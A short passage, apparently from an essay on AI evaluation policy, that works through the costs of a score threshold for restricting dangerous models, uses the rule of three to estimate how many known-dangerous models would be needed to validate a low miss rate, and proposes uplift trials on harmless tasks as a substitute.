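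A low threshold saves money only if it misses very few dangerous models. If each miss costs 100 units, restricting models that score 40 or more costs 630 units plus 100 for each miss. That is cheaper than restricting every model only if the threshold misses at most two of the 100 dangerous models. By the rule of three, an evaluator would have to test about 150 models already known to be dangerous, and miss none, to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 2%. No such collection exists, but evaluators could assemble a substitute from models shown to help novices with a difficult harmless task. Each model would need its own group in an uplift trial.
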